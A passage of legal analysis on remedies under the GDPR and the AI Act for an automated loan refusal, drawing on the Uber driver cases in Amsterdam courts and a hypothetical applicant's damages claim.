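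Complying with the AI Act's rules on human oversight may not protect the lender either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still be automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their duties and made overseers aware of automation bias. The Act governs only how companies set up oversight. This scholarly argument relies on the SCHUFA ruling, and a court could disagree.

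A court may also undo the decision. In April 2021, in a separate case, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber hadn't defended the case, so this was a default judgment and offers little guidance on how much human involvement would have been enough. Reinstatement also suits drivers better than loan applicants. A driver can get back an account he had before, but if a court annuls the refusal of Ms Brandt's application, she still has no loan. The more natural remedy is a new decision by somebody who looks at her closing statement.

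Companies that withhold a court-ordered explanation can face daily penalties. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber hadn't given two drivers all the information that the Court of Appeal had ordered. Uber had supplied more details about its human review, but not about the factors and logic in the automated part. By then it owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the judge refused to cap the amount. The penalty was for failing to comply with the order, not for the original review.

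Fines go to the state, so people who want compensation usually have to bring their own claim. The Swiss group PersonalData.io told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for Uber drivers. In a separate Dutch collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. Uber's drivers would still have to prove this in court.

Ms Brandt would have to show that the breach caused her harm. If she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 11% instead of 7%, the extra interest would be about €400 in the first year. The lender could reply that a careful underwriter would have refused her too, because the bureau still listed the repaid loan. Her best answer would be that anyone conducting a meaningful review would have called her, and that she had the closing statement ready.
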